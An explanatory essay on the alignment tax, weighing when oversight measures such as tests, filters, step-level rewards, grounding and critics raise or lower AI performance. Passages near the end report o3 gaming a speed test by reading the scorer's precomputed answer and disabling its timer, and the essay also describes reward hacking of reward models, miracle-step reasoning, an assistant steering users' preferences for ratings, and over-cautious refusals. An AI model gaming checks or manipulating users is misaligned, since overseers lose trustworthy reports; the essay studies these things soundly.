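# Oversight that improves AI performance and oversight that only costs it

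## What oversight costs a developer and what it returns

Oversight of an AI system is any way that people, or tools acting for them, check or correct what the system does. Examples include a programmer reading AI-written code before using it, a company filtering a chatbot's answers, and a laboratory testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. All oversight takes money or time. Some forms also improve the product for the developer (the company that trains and sells the system), while others make it slower, more expensive or weaker.

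Tests are a form of oversight when a coding assistant runs them on a function it has written and fixes a failure before the customer notices. A developer with no interest in safety would still want them, because customers pay for code that works. By contrast, a chatbot filter meant to block questions about growing dangerous bacteria can also block a biology student's homework question. The developer has then paid to run the filter and annoyed a customer, while the benefit, a slightly lower chance that somebody makes a weapon, goes mostly to people who never used the chatbot.

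The performance, money or time a developer loses by adopting a safety or oversight measure is usually called the *alignment tax*. The tax is negative if the measure leaves the developer better off than without it, as the tests do, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues for seeking out such measures. A measure's private benefit is what it returns to the developer that adopts it, and its public benefit is what it returns to everyone else. The filter has a large public benefit but little private benefit. If developers won't adopt such a measure on their own, a government can impose a *mandate*, a legal duty to adopt a measure or meet a standard, with a penalty for failing to.

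Much oversight depends on *legibility*, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow a system's reasoning or output. A pupil who shows the working in a maths exam is legible because the teacher can find the line where the sum went wrong. Many current AI models similarly write a *chain of thought* (CoT), which is text a reasoning model produces for itself before it answers or acts. A person or a second model can act as a monitor by reading it. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning and actions whether it is misbehaving, and the *monitorability tax* is the extra computing or lost capability that a developer accepts to keep it. The text's usefulness to a monitor also depends on the model's *no-CoT capability*, which is what it can do without writing out any reasoning, and its *CoT controllability*, which is how far it can shape its written reasoning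 when instructed to.

Developers also oversee a model during training, when they reward it for good work. They can reward only the final result, which is called *outcome supervision*, or each step of the reasoning, which is called *process supervision*. Both require a *verifier*, which is a program, model or person that decides whether an output is correct.

### From a tax to a possible bonus

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a talk that the researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In the talk, Christiano called a system aligned if it robustly tries to do what its operator wants. He saw a possible tension between a system being aligned and being competent, and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

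Christiano's distinction between two ways of dealing with such a cost is still useful. *Alignment Tax*, an entry by markovial on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that companies and governments can find the will to *pay* the tax, bearing the extra expense and holding a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can also *reduce* the tax, by improving methods that are easy to align or making existing methods easier to align, until the aligned version costs little more than the unaligned one. A mandate is a way of paying the tax, while a cheaper and more accurate filter reduces it.

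markovial also describes the two ends of the scale. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all its usefulness. The scale stops at zero, which fits the way Christiano had divided the subject: in the diagram from the talk, posted as *ai alignment landscape*, alignment and competence are separate branches, and the tax falls on alignment alone. The coding assistant's tests sit awkwardly in that scheme, since a single test run makes the code easier to check and more often right.

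Measurements soon showed that the cost could be negative, and one 2021 paper included the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". In that paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested a very mild intervention. They placed a long prompt before each question to the model, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They compared scores with and without the prompt on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). On two tests of writing Python code, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

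The prompt did not improve performance on every test. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores at every model size, though changes to the test's format affected scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance. The coding result does show that the same measure can lower a weak model's performance and raise a stronger one's.

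OpenAI's InstructGPT was a much heavier intervention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers started with GPT-3, a model trained to predict text from the internet. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward for further training. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a form of oversight because people judged the model's outputs and the researchers used those judgements to correct it.

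The trained model scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on translation from French to English. Mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training reversed much of the decline. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point worked less well.

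Contractors still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Academic tests favour classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The losses were therefore largely in tasks for which customers used the models less.

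### The forms of cost and return

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. Performance taxes are losses in what the finished model can do. Development taxes are the researchers' time, the computing and the pay for human raters. Time-to-deployment taxes are the days it takes to turn a raw model into one fit to release.

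Lower accuracy is the easiest performance tax to see, and Leike proposes converting it into the extra computing needed to make up for it, which has a price. If the aligned model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, it needs twice the computing at the time of use, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of tasks, it produces three extra answers on those tasks, a tax of 30%. The essay gives 40% because it also counts the first answer, which the unaligned model has to produce too. The conversion assumes that more attempts recover the lost performance. Where they don't, the loss can't be expressed as an amount of computing.

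Refusing legitimate requests is also a performance tax, and standard tests can miss it. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and more people adopted them, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. Delay during use is another performance tax. If a second model must approve each step, the product is slower for the customer even if its answers are just as good.

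TheFLOP count for InstructGPT gives a much lower development cost than an estimate that includes labour. The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike roughly guessed that the whole project, including staff and raters, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Labour was the larger part of that cost. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it preserves the model's abilities and also fits into their existing training without much added complexity.

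A developer that releases a model later loses sales from customers who would have paid for it as it was. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, by Leike's account, and the same process later took about three because the team could reuse data and code. Leike doubted that the time required would keep shrinking, since more capable models will at some point need new alignment methods.

The most measurable return from oversight is fewer errors. On tasks where the answer should use only information that the customer supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Customer trust and avoided liability are harder to measure. A hospital may buy an assistant because every recommendation comes with a source that a doctor can open, but it will rarely report how much of the price that feature was worth, and nobody can count the lawsuits that oversight prevented.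 An assessment based only on measured quantities will therefore tend to record the costs of oversight more fully than its returns.

These returns should grow as AI systems take actions as well as answer questions. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that safety becomes critical to usefulness as models become more agentic, meaning that they carry out tasks with less supervision. It also cautions against relying on this, because markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes. A developer can therefore lose money on a safety measure for years before customers want it.

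### When a check pays for itself

A small invented example puts these costs and returns on one scale. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks, gets 80% of its jobs right. A correct result earns the developer 10 and a wrong one loses an amount L, in refunds, repairs or lost custom. Without any check the developer can expect, per job,

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × L = 8 − 0.2L.

The developer now adds a check that costs 0.3 per job. It withholds half of the wrong results, which is the point of it, and also 5% of the correct ones. A withheld result earns nothing and loses nothing. Correct results that reach the customer fall from 80% of jobs to 76%, and wrong ones from 20% to 10%, so the developer can expect

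0.76 × 10 − 0.1 × L − 0.3 = 7.3 − 0.1L.

The check therefore costs 0.7 per job, made up of 0.3 to run it and 0.4 in good work thrown away. It saves 0.1L per job, so it is worth running only if L exceeds 7.

| Loss from a wrong result (L) | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

The check is the same in each row, but it has an alignment tax of 0.2 per job at L = 5 and a negative tax of 1.3 per job at L = 20. The same agent might belong in the top row when it drafts birthday invitations and in the bottom row when it pays invoices.

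In general, let p be the share of jobs the agent gets right, V the value of a correct result, c the cost of the check, d the share of wrong results it catches and f the share of correct results it wrongly withholds. The check pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c + p × f × V.

As the agent improves, the left side shrinks because there are fewer mistakes to catch, and the right side grows a little because there is more good work to withhold. If accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and nothing else changes, the break-even loss goes from 7 to 31. A check that was worthwhile on last year's model can be a net loss on this year's. But developers give better agents bigger jobs, which raises L and favors the check. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which lowers d and counts against it. Which effects are larger has to be tested for each oversight measure.

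The example also shows how a check can benefit the public without benefiting the developer. Suppose a wrong result costs the developer 5 and other people a further 15. The developer's own loss puts it in the top row, where dropping the check is in its interest. Counting everyone's losses gives the bottom row, where the check is worth 1.3 a job. A liability rule that made the developer pay the other 15 would lead it to keep the check without any change in the technology. A sufficiently cheaper check would also lead it to do so. These are Christiano's two routes.

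The sums leave out the option of sending withheld results to a person or letting the agent try again, which would recover part of the lost 0.4 at some further cost. L is also an average, so if most errors are trivial and one in ten thousand is ruinous, the developer may have no good estimate of it.

### Compared with what?

Even when every quantity is known, whether oversight shows up as a tax or a gain depends on whether performance is measured over the results that reach customers or over all jobs. In the example, the check raises the share of delivered results that are correct from 80% to 88%, but lowers the share of all jobs that end in a correct result from 80% to 76%.

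Research papers differ in the same way over which model to compare with. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in general performance from the pretrained model, the raw predictor of text, to the model after safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) compares with a later model, one that has already learned to reason at length, and counts no tax if safety training leaves its reasoning at least as good. If a model scores 60 on a reasoning test after pretraining, 75 after reasoning training and 70 after safety training, it has gained 10 points compared with the pretrained model but lost 5 compared with the reasoning model.

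Developers now build reasoning models in a similar sequence. *Safety Tax* (2025) examines a two-stage process in which reasoning training made models better at reasoning but less safe, and safety training then restored their safety but made them somewhat worse at reasoning. Comparing the final model with the model just before safety training, rather than with the original model, isolates the effect of the safety training.

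*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) compared Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with human feedback, with Chinchilla, the language model it was built on, both with and without a prompt asking for good dialogue. On TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, Sparrow did significantly better than the unprompted model and no worse than the prompted one. The prompted model is the fairer comparison because a prompt costs almost nothing, so we can't learn much from the gain over unprompted Chinchilla about what the expensive training added.

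When a developer is deciding whether to use a form of oversight, the useful baseline is whatever it would otherwise ship. This may be last month's version or the same agent with a cheaper check, but it is seldom the raw model.

### Better performance and more safety

An oversight measure that raises performance against a fair baseline has not necessarily made the system safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely the scores researchers use as evidence of safety follow general ability. They gathered results for 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and extracted the single component that best explained the differences between the models, accounting for about 71% of the variation. Each model's position on that component is its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with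 every benchmark scored so that higher means safer, and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
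| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, the top four rows are in effect capability tests. One of them is GPQA, which researchers had used in experiments on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. A method that raises GPQA scores may be good engineering, but training a bigger model would also have raised them. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

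The finding comes from comparing different models, so it cannot show what a particular measure does to one model. The chat models also date from early 2024 or before. An improvement can be real even on a test whose scores correlate highly with capability, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people, whatever the reason. Still, a higher score on such a test is not enough by itself to show that an oversight measure improved safety.

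*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on newer models released in 2024 and 2025, found an even looser connection. It measured knowledge with two exam-style tests. Knowledge correlated with success at customer-service tasks (+0.60, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation was −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Extending the blackmail comparison to 40 models shrank the −0.44 to −0.16, but the uncertainty was wide enough that the change might be noise.

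So the stronger claim that more capable models are *less* safe calls for caution. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that several benchmarks find more capable models more vulnerable to attack or more likely to misbehave, but it calls the evidence preliminary. Wang and colleagues themselves saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests on seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared on 18 models (+0.02).

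Weak models can also look safe because they fail. AgentHarm, one of the tests in that study, gives agents harmful tasks and scores a botched attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest science scores, was the safest of the 18 models by this measure. Conversely, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that an evaluator may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because, unlike GPT-2, it could help design weapons.

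InstructGPT had already shown this within a single training method. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following instructions, and whether that was safer depended on who gave them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises. For an oversight measure, that means running the same model with and without the measure and reporting both how much useful work the model does and how much harm it does when someone asks for harm.

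## Rewarding correct reasoning steps in training

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that process supervision, which rewards correct reasoning steps, made a model's answers to mathematics problems more accurate and its reasoning easier to check. They suggested that developers might adopt it for the accuracy and get the safety benefit as well. Within two years, a widely copied recipe for training reasoning models did not include it.

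### How step-level rewards work

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and writes three lines:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom, so cancel them.
3. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, but the second step is invalid. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 in the same way would give 1/4 instead of 1/2. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this cancellation to illustrate a fault they found repeatedly in a trained model, which reached right answers by numerical coincidence.

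Suppose a model's solution has a correct first line, an error in the second, and a correct final answer. Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, so it gives the solution full reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat all of it, including the error. Process supervision rewards the first line but not the second.

People can't read every step of every solution a model writes during training, so developers build a *reward model*, which predicts human judgements, like the second model in InstructGPT's training. People label the steps in a sample of solutions as right or wrong, and the reward model learns to score unlabelled steps. Developers can then use its scores to select the best of many attempts at a problem, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

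Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores of the steps together to estimate the probability that every step is right. If a reward model gave the three lines above 0.99, 0.04 and 0.90 (invented figures), the solution would score about 0.04. A solution that divided top and bottom by 16 might get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, and so score about 0.96, whereas a check of the final answer would rate the two solutions the same.

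### The case for a negative tax

The OpenAI team used models built from GPT-4 and problems from MATH, a standard set of hard school mathematics problems. Contractors marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first wrong one. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one method. The data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make each label more useful, the researchers mostly showed contractors solutions that had reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions in a similar way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

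For the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems kept out of the training data, and the step-trained reward model picked one solution per problem. Its pick had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers did slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The step-trained model beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

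Lightman and colleagues also tested the methods on recent American school exams and competitions, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. Each method chose from 100 solutions per problem.

| Exam | Questions | Step-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
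| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On the three AP exams the outcome-trained reward model did worse than counting votes, so it was not a hard rival to beat there.

The two reward models had also learned from different solutions. To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small models on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model instead of humans to label them. Process supervision still performed better. They explain that it makes *credit assignment* easier, which means working out which part of a solution caused the result. If a twenty-step solution ends in a wrong answer, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while step labels show where it is.

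"Let's Verify Step by Step" concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, which could lead to wider adoption, but added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. In the terms of Jan Leike, a co-author, only the performance tax was negative. The development tax was positive, because 800,000 human labels cost far more than a program that compares final answers. The experiment also used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. The team deliberately left out the next step, training the model that writes the solutions.

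### The same accuracy with different reasoning

In an earlier study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found almost no gain in accuracy. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because people supplied every step. Annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions with the right final answer.

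| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome only, with an outcome-trained reward model choosing the solution | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human steps, with a step-trained reward model choosing the solution | 14.1% | 3.5% |

One of the faulty solutions was for a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the figure to 12. This was the correct answer because the question asked about two days.

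The rates of faulty reasoning are rough. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if a fault counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' accuracy results to scale, since Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels.

The first two rows of the table show little benefit for a company that sells answers. It would have to pay for a full written solution to each training problem, hundreds of tokens (word fragments) instead of the one to four in a final answer, to gain about a point of accuracy. A company that sells tutoring would benefit more, because its product would explain things wrongly half as often. Sound reasoning also helped a model decline problems it was likely to get wrong. When the system in the last row declined the 30% of problems on which its reward model had least confidence,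 the error rate on the rest fell fivefold, to 2.7%, compared with a threefold fall for the outcome-trained version.

The two kinds of supervision also overlap, because a reward model trained on final answers can learn to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues trained one that agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time, presumably because spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. Training against that reward model rather than directly against the answers cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

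### A cheaper method that performed better

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero with almost no supervision of its reasoning. A program rewarded correct final answers to mathematics problems and code that passed test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, went to responses that put the reasoning between the right markers. The team chose not to score the content of the reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

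The method compares attempts at the same question and needs no step labels or reward model. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer's training signal was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, and training makes every word of an answer more or less likely according to that number. Training therefore discourages good steps in failed attempts and encourages mistakes in successful ones. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) calls this approach crude but workable for shorter tasks.

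DeepSeek had tried process rewards too, and Guo and colleagues list them among their unsuccessful attempts. Unless a problem is neatly laid out, it is hard to tell where one step ends and the next begins. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard. Models were not reliable enough as labellers, and human labelling could not keep up with the scale of training. A model trained against a reward model also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*, so the developer must keep retraining it. Step scores did help to pick the best of several finished answers, the use that Lightman and colleagues had tested. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefit was small compared with the extra computing. Guo and colleagues give no scores for this comparison, and they say their failure does not prove the approach can't work.

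Other developers also began rewarding final answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) calls this the conventional approach for mathematics, and *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) describes outcome rewards from automatic checks as the typical starting point for training reasoning models. Zhang includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 in this shift, although OpenAI has not published its full training method.

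Process supervision was no worse than it had been in 2023, but the alternative had improved, which raised the baseline. Suppose a model scores 60 with majority voting and 70 with step rewards, a tax of −10. If a cheaper method then reaches 80, the same step rewards carry a tax of +10. Neither figure measures the faulty reasoning behind right answers, which Uesato and colleagues had to pay annotators to find. A developer that adopted step rewards for their accuracy will drop them at that point, however much they help with safety. Lightman and colleagues were right that a negative tax encourages adoption, but it does so only until a cheaper method performs better.

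### Step rewards in mathematics since 2025

A model trained only on final answers can still reach them through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and gave it 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. It found the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but it found a right answer with sound reasoning on only 27%. Some of the unsound solutions contained what the researchers call *miracle steps*, where the reasoning goes wrong and the model then writes the correct result without deriving it. Memorization is a likely cause. When the model had to answer the problems with miracle steps without reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems where it had reached the right answer through other kinds of flawed reasoning.

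They then replaced the answer check with a reward model that scored each whole solution against criteria written for that problem. The share of problems with a sound solution rose from 27% to 63%, the share with any right answer rose to about 84%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. In this experiment, grading the reasoning again had a negative tax, this time compared with answer checking, which had displaced it. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, supplied the example scores and judged the final results. Human checks found that its judgments did not favour the new method, but Mang and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from the criteria and how much from learning from a stronger model.

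Larger models had the same fault. They were tested on 32 problems chosen because the small model's right answers to them had all relied on unsound reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 right answers, and OpenAI's o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Because the problems were chosen this way and the models date from 2025, these rates don't show how often a user today would encounter a miracle step.

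DeepSeek went back to grading reasoning when it wanted a model that could write proofs, which have no final number to check. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, trained a verifier on the scores, and used the verifier to reward a proof-writing model. At first the verifier could get full reward for giving a bad proof the correct low score even if the faults it described were made up, so the team trained another model to check that the faults were real. By the last two rounds, models did all the labelling. The proof-writing model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The method is related to the 2023 one, but the verifier gives one score to the whole proof instead of scoring each step. DeepSeek's motive was again performance, because automatic checks did not work on proofs written in ordinary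 language, which a proof-checking program cannot read.

Step scores alone are still a poor training target. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models purely on such scores and got rewards above 0.9 with true accuracy below 4%. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a conventional step scorer collapsed in under 50 rounds. One remedy is to mix in some outcome rewards. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adjusts the step scores of solutions that end in a wrong answer, so that they earn no credit merely for being fluent. It reports consistent gains in accuracy.

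Step rewards can raise accuracy while making the reasoning worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. Rewarding steps gave 63.7% accuracy and rewarding answers gave 53.8%. But on 45 solutions examined more closely, the reasoning was coherent in 10 of those from the step-rewarded model, against 18 from the answer-rewarded one. The reward checked whether the numbers in each step matched a reference solution, so the model could earn it with correct calculations even if the argument contradicted itself. A blend of nine parts step reward to one part answer reward kept most of the accuracy, at 61.1%, and produced 27 coherent solutions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that not every step reward makes reasoning more legible.

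### Why agents have revived the idea

Agents give developers a new commercial reason to reward steps. According to Zhang, an agent's task commonly takes 10 to 100 turns, each with an action such as a search or a file edit, and hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the only reward comes at the end, a wrong action at turn 3 causes dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty. On hard tasks, all the attempts in a group may fail, so every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from them. Of the 56 main credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey, 31 deal wholly or partly with agents and 21 with reasoning alone.

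*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) simply adds a score for each step to the outcome reward. It cites an earlier system, RLAnything, in which this combination consistently beat outcome rewards alone for agents that operate a computer screen, play text games or write code.

Step labels have also become much cheaper. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) described human labels as high-quality but very expensive. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gets its step scores from a general-purpose model, without human labels or extra training. It also cites evidence that specially trained step scorers do worse than ordinary prompted models on unfamiliar problems. These results address much of DeepSeek's objection about cost, but not its objection about reward hacking. *My FAULT* (2026) therefore keeps the final outcome as the trusted signal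 and limits how much credit any step can earn.

These rewards don't necessarily bring the safety benefit that Lightman and colleagues saw in rewarding reasoning that people endorse, because many of the new methods calculate a step's credit from how the attempt ended. Uesato and colleagues had already noted that a person judging a step can assess it on its merits or defer to its results. They give the example of an assistant that steers its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, so that it earns better ratings later. A step score that measures progress towards high ratings would reward this steering, whereas people who judge each action on its merits would give it no credit for the later ratings.

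*ProCAP* (2026) assesses each turn separately for compliance with the task's requirements, adaptation to new information, and progress. A turn that breaks a core requirement cannot earn positive credit, however much progress it makes. Developers have a commercial reason to want this, since customers don't want an agent that finishes the job by ignoring their instructions. It protects other people only if the requirements include their interests.

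## Sources, tests and machine-checked proofs

A developer can check a model's work during training and each time it answers. The model can cite documents for its claims, run tests on its code, or write a proof that another program checks line by line. Wrong answers get past these checks at very different rates, and each check's rate limits how much computing is useful in searching for a right answer.

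### Answers with sources

*Grounding* means having a model answer from documents instead of from memory. The system searches the web or a private collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with a citation for each claim. No one checks the claim against the cited passage unless the reader opens the link or the developer has a second model do it.

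Search greatly improves accuracy on simple factual questions. OpenAI reported in *New tools for building agents* (2025) that a version of GPT-4o built for web search correctly answered 90% of the questions in a test called SimpleQA, against 38% for GPT-4o without search. SimpleQA asks for single facts, such as a name or a date, and its makers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the gain on a typical customer's questions is probably smaller.

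Legal research is harder, because the right answer may depend on several cases and on whether a later court overruled them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to GPT-4 and to commercial tools that retrieve legal documents. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on 33% and Lexis+ AI on 17%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, a clear loss of performance. The commercial tools may not run on GPT-4, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

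Citations often fail to support the claims they accompany. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) split models' answers to medical questions into individual statements and had another model compare each one with the cited pages. Its verdicts agreed with doctors' consensus 88% of the time. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support in the cited sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

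An accurate citation can also mislead if the source itself is wrong. In a test reported in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Comparing the claims with the papers would not have exposed the problem, since the papers did contain the claims.

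Developers have a weak incentive to fix bad citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, found that the answers people rated as more useful tended to have worse citations. Customers notice fluency at once but have to follow a citation to discover that it is bad. Developers therefore benefit from grounding mostly because search makes answers right more often, and they can get that benefit while leaving the citations unreliable.

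### Tests and model critics

A software test runs a program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. If the test fails, the model can read the error message and repair the code. The developer can also have the model write many programs and keep one that passes.

Using tests to select among a model's attempts can turn a weak model into a strong system. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark that uses each project's own tests to judge a repair. With one attempt per bug, the model fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per bug, and so 250 times the computing, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56%, about three and a half times as many. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The experiment relied on the right tests already existing,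 which is seldom the case when a customer reports a new bug.

Without tests to identify the right answers, the extra attempts helped much less. A small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 83% of school mathematics problems in 100 attempts and to 98% in 10,000. But the developer has to pick one answer, and majority voting and reward models picked correctly about 40.5% of the time from 100 attempts and 41.4% from 10,000.

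A model critic, which reads an answer and looks for mistakes, can stand in for missing tests, but the results depend heavily on how the developer sets it up. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review and revise its own answers to primary-school word problems with no outside information. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two, which took five calls to the model instead of one. GPT-4 replaced more right answers with wrong ones than it corrected. Current models may do better.

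Training a critic for the job works better. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code and describe them, then trained a model to find such bugs. For naturally occurring errors in model-written code, people preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, which take programmers time to check.

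Models can also pass a test without doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes asking OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. o3 got an excellent score without doing so. It searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off a function that the software needed to time the program properly.

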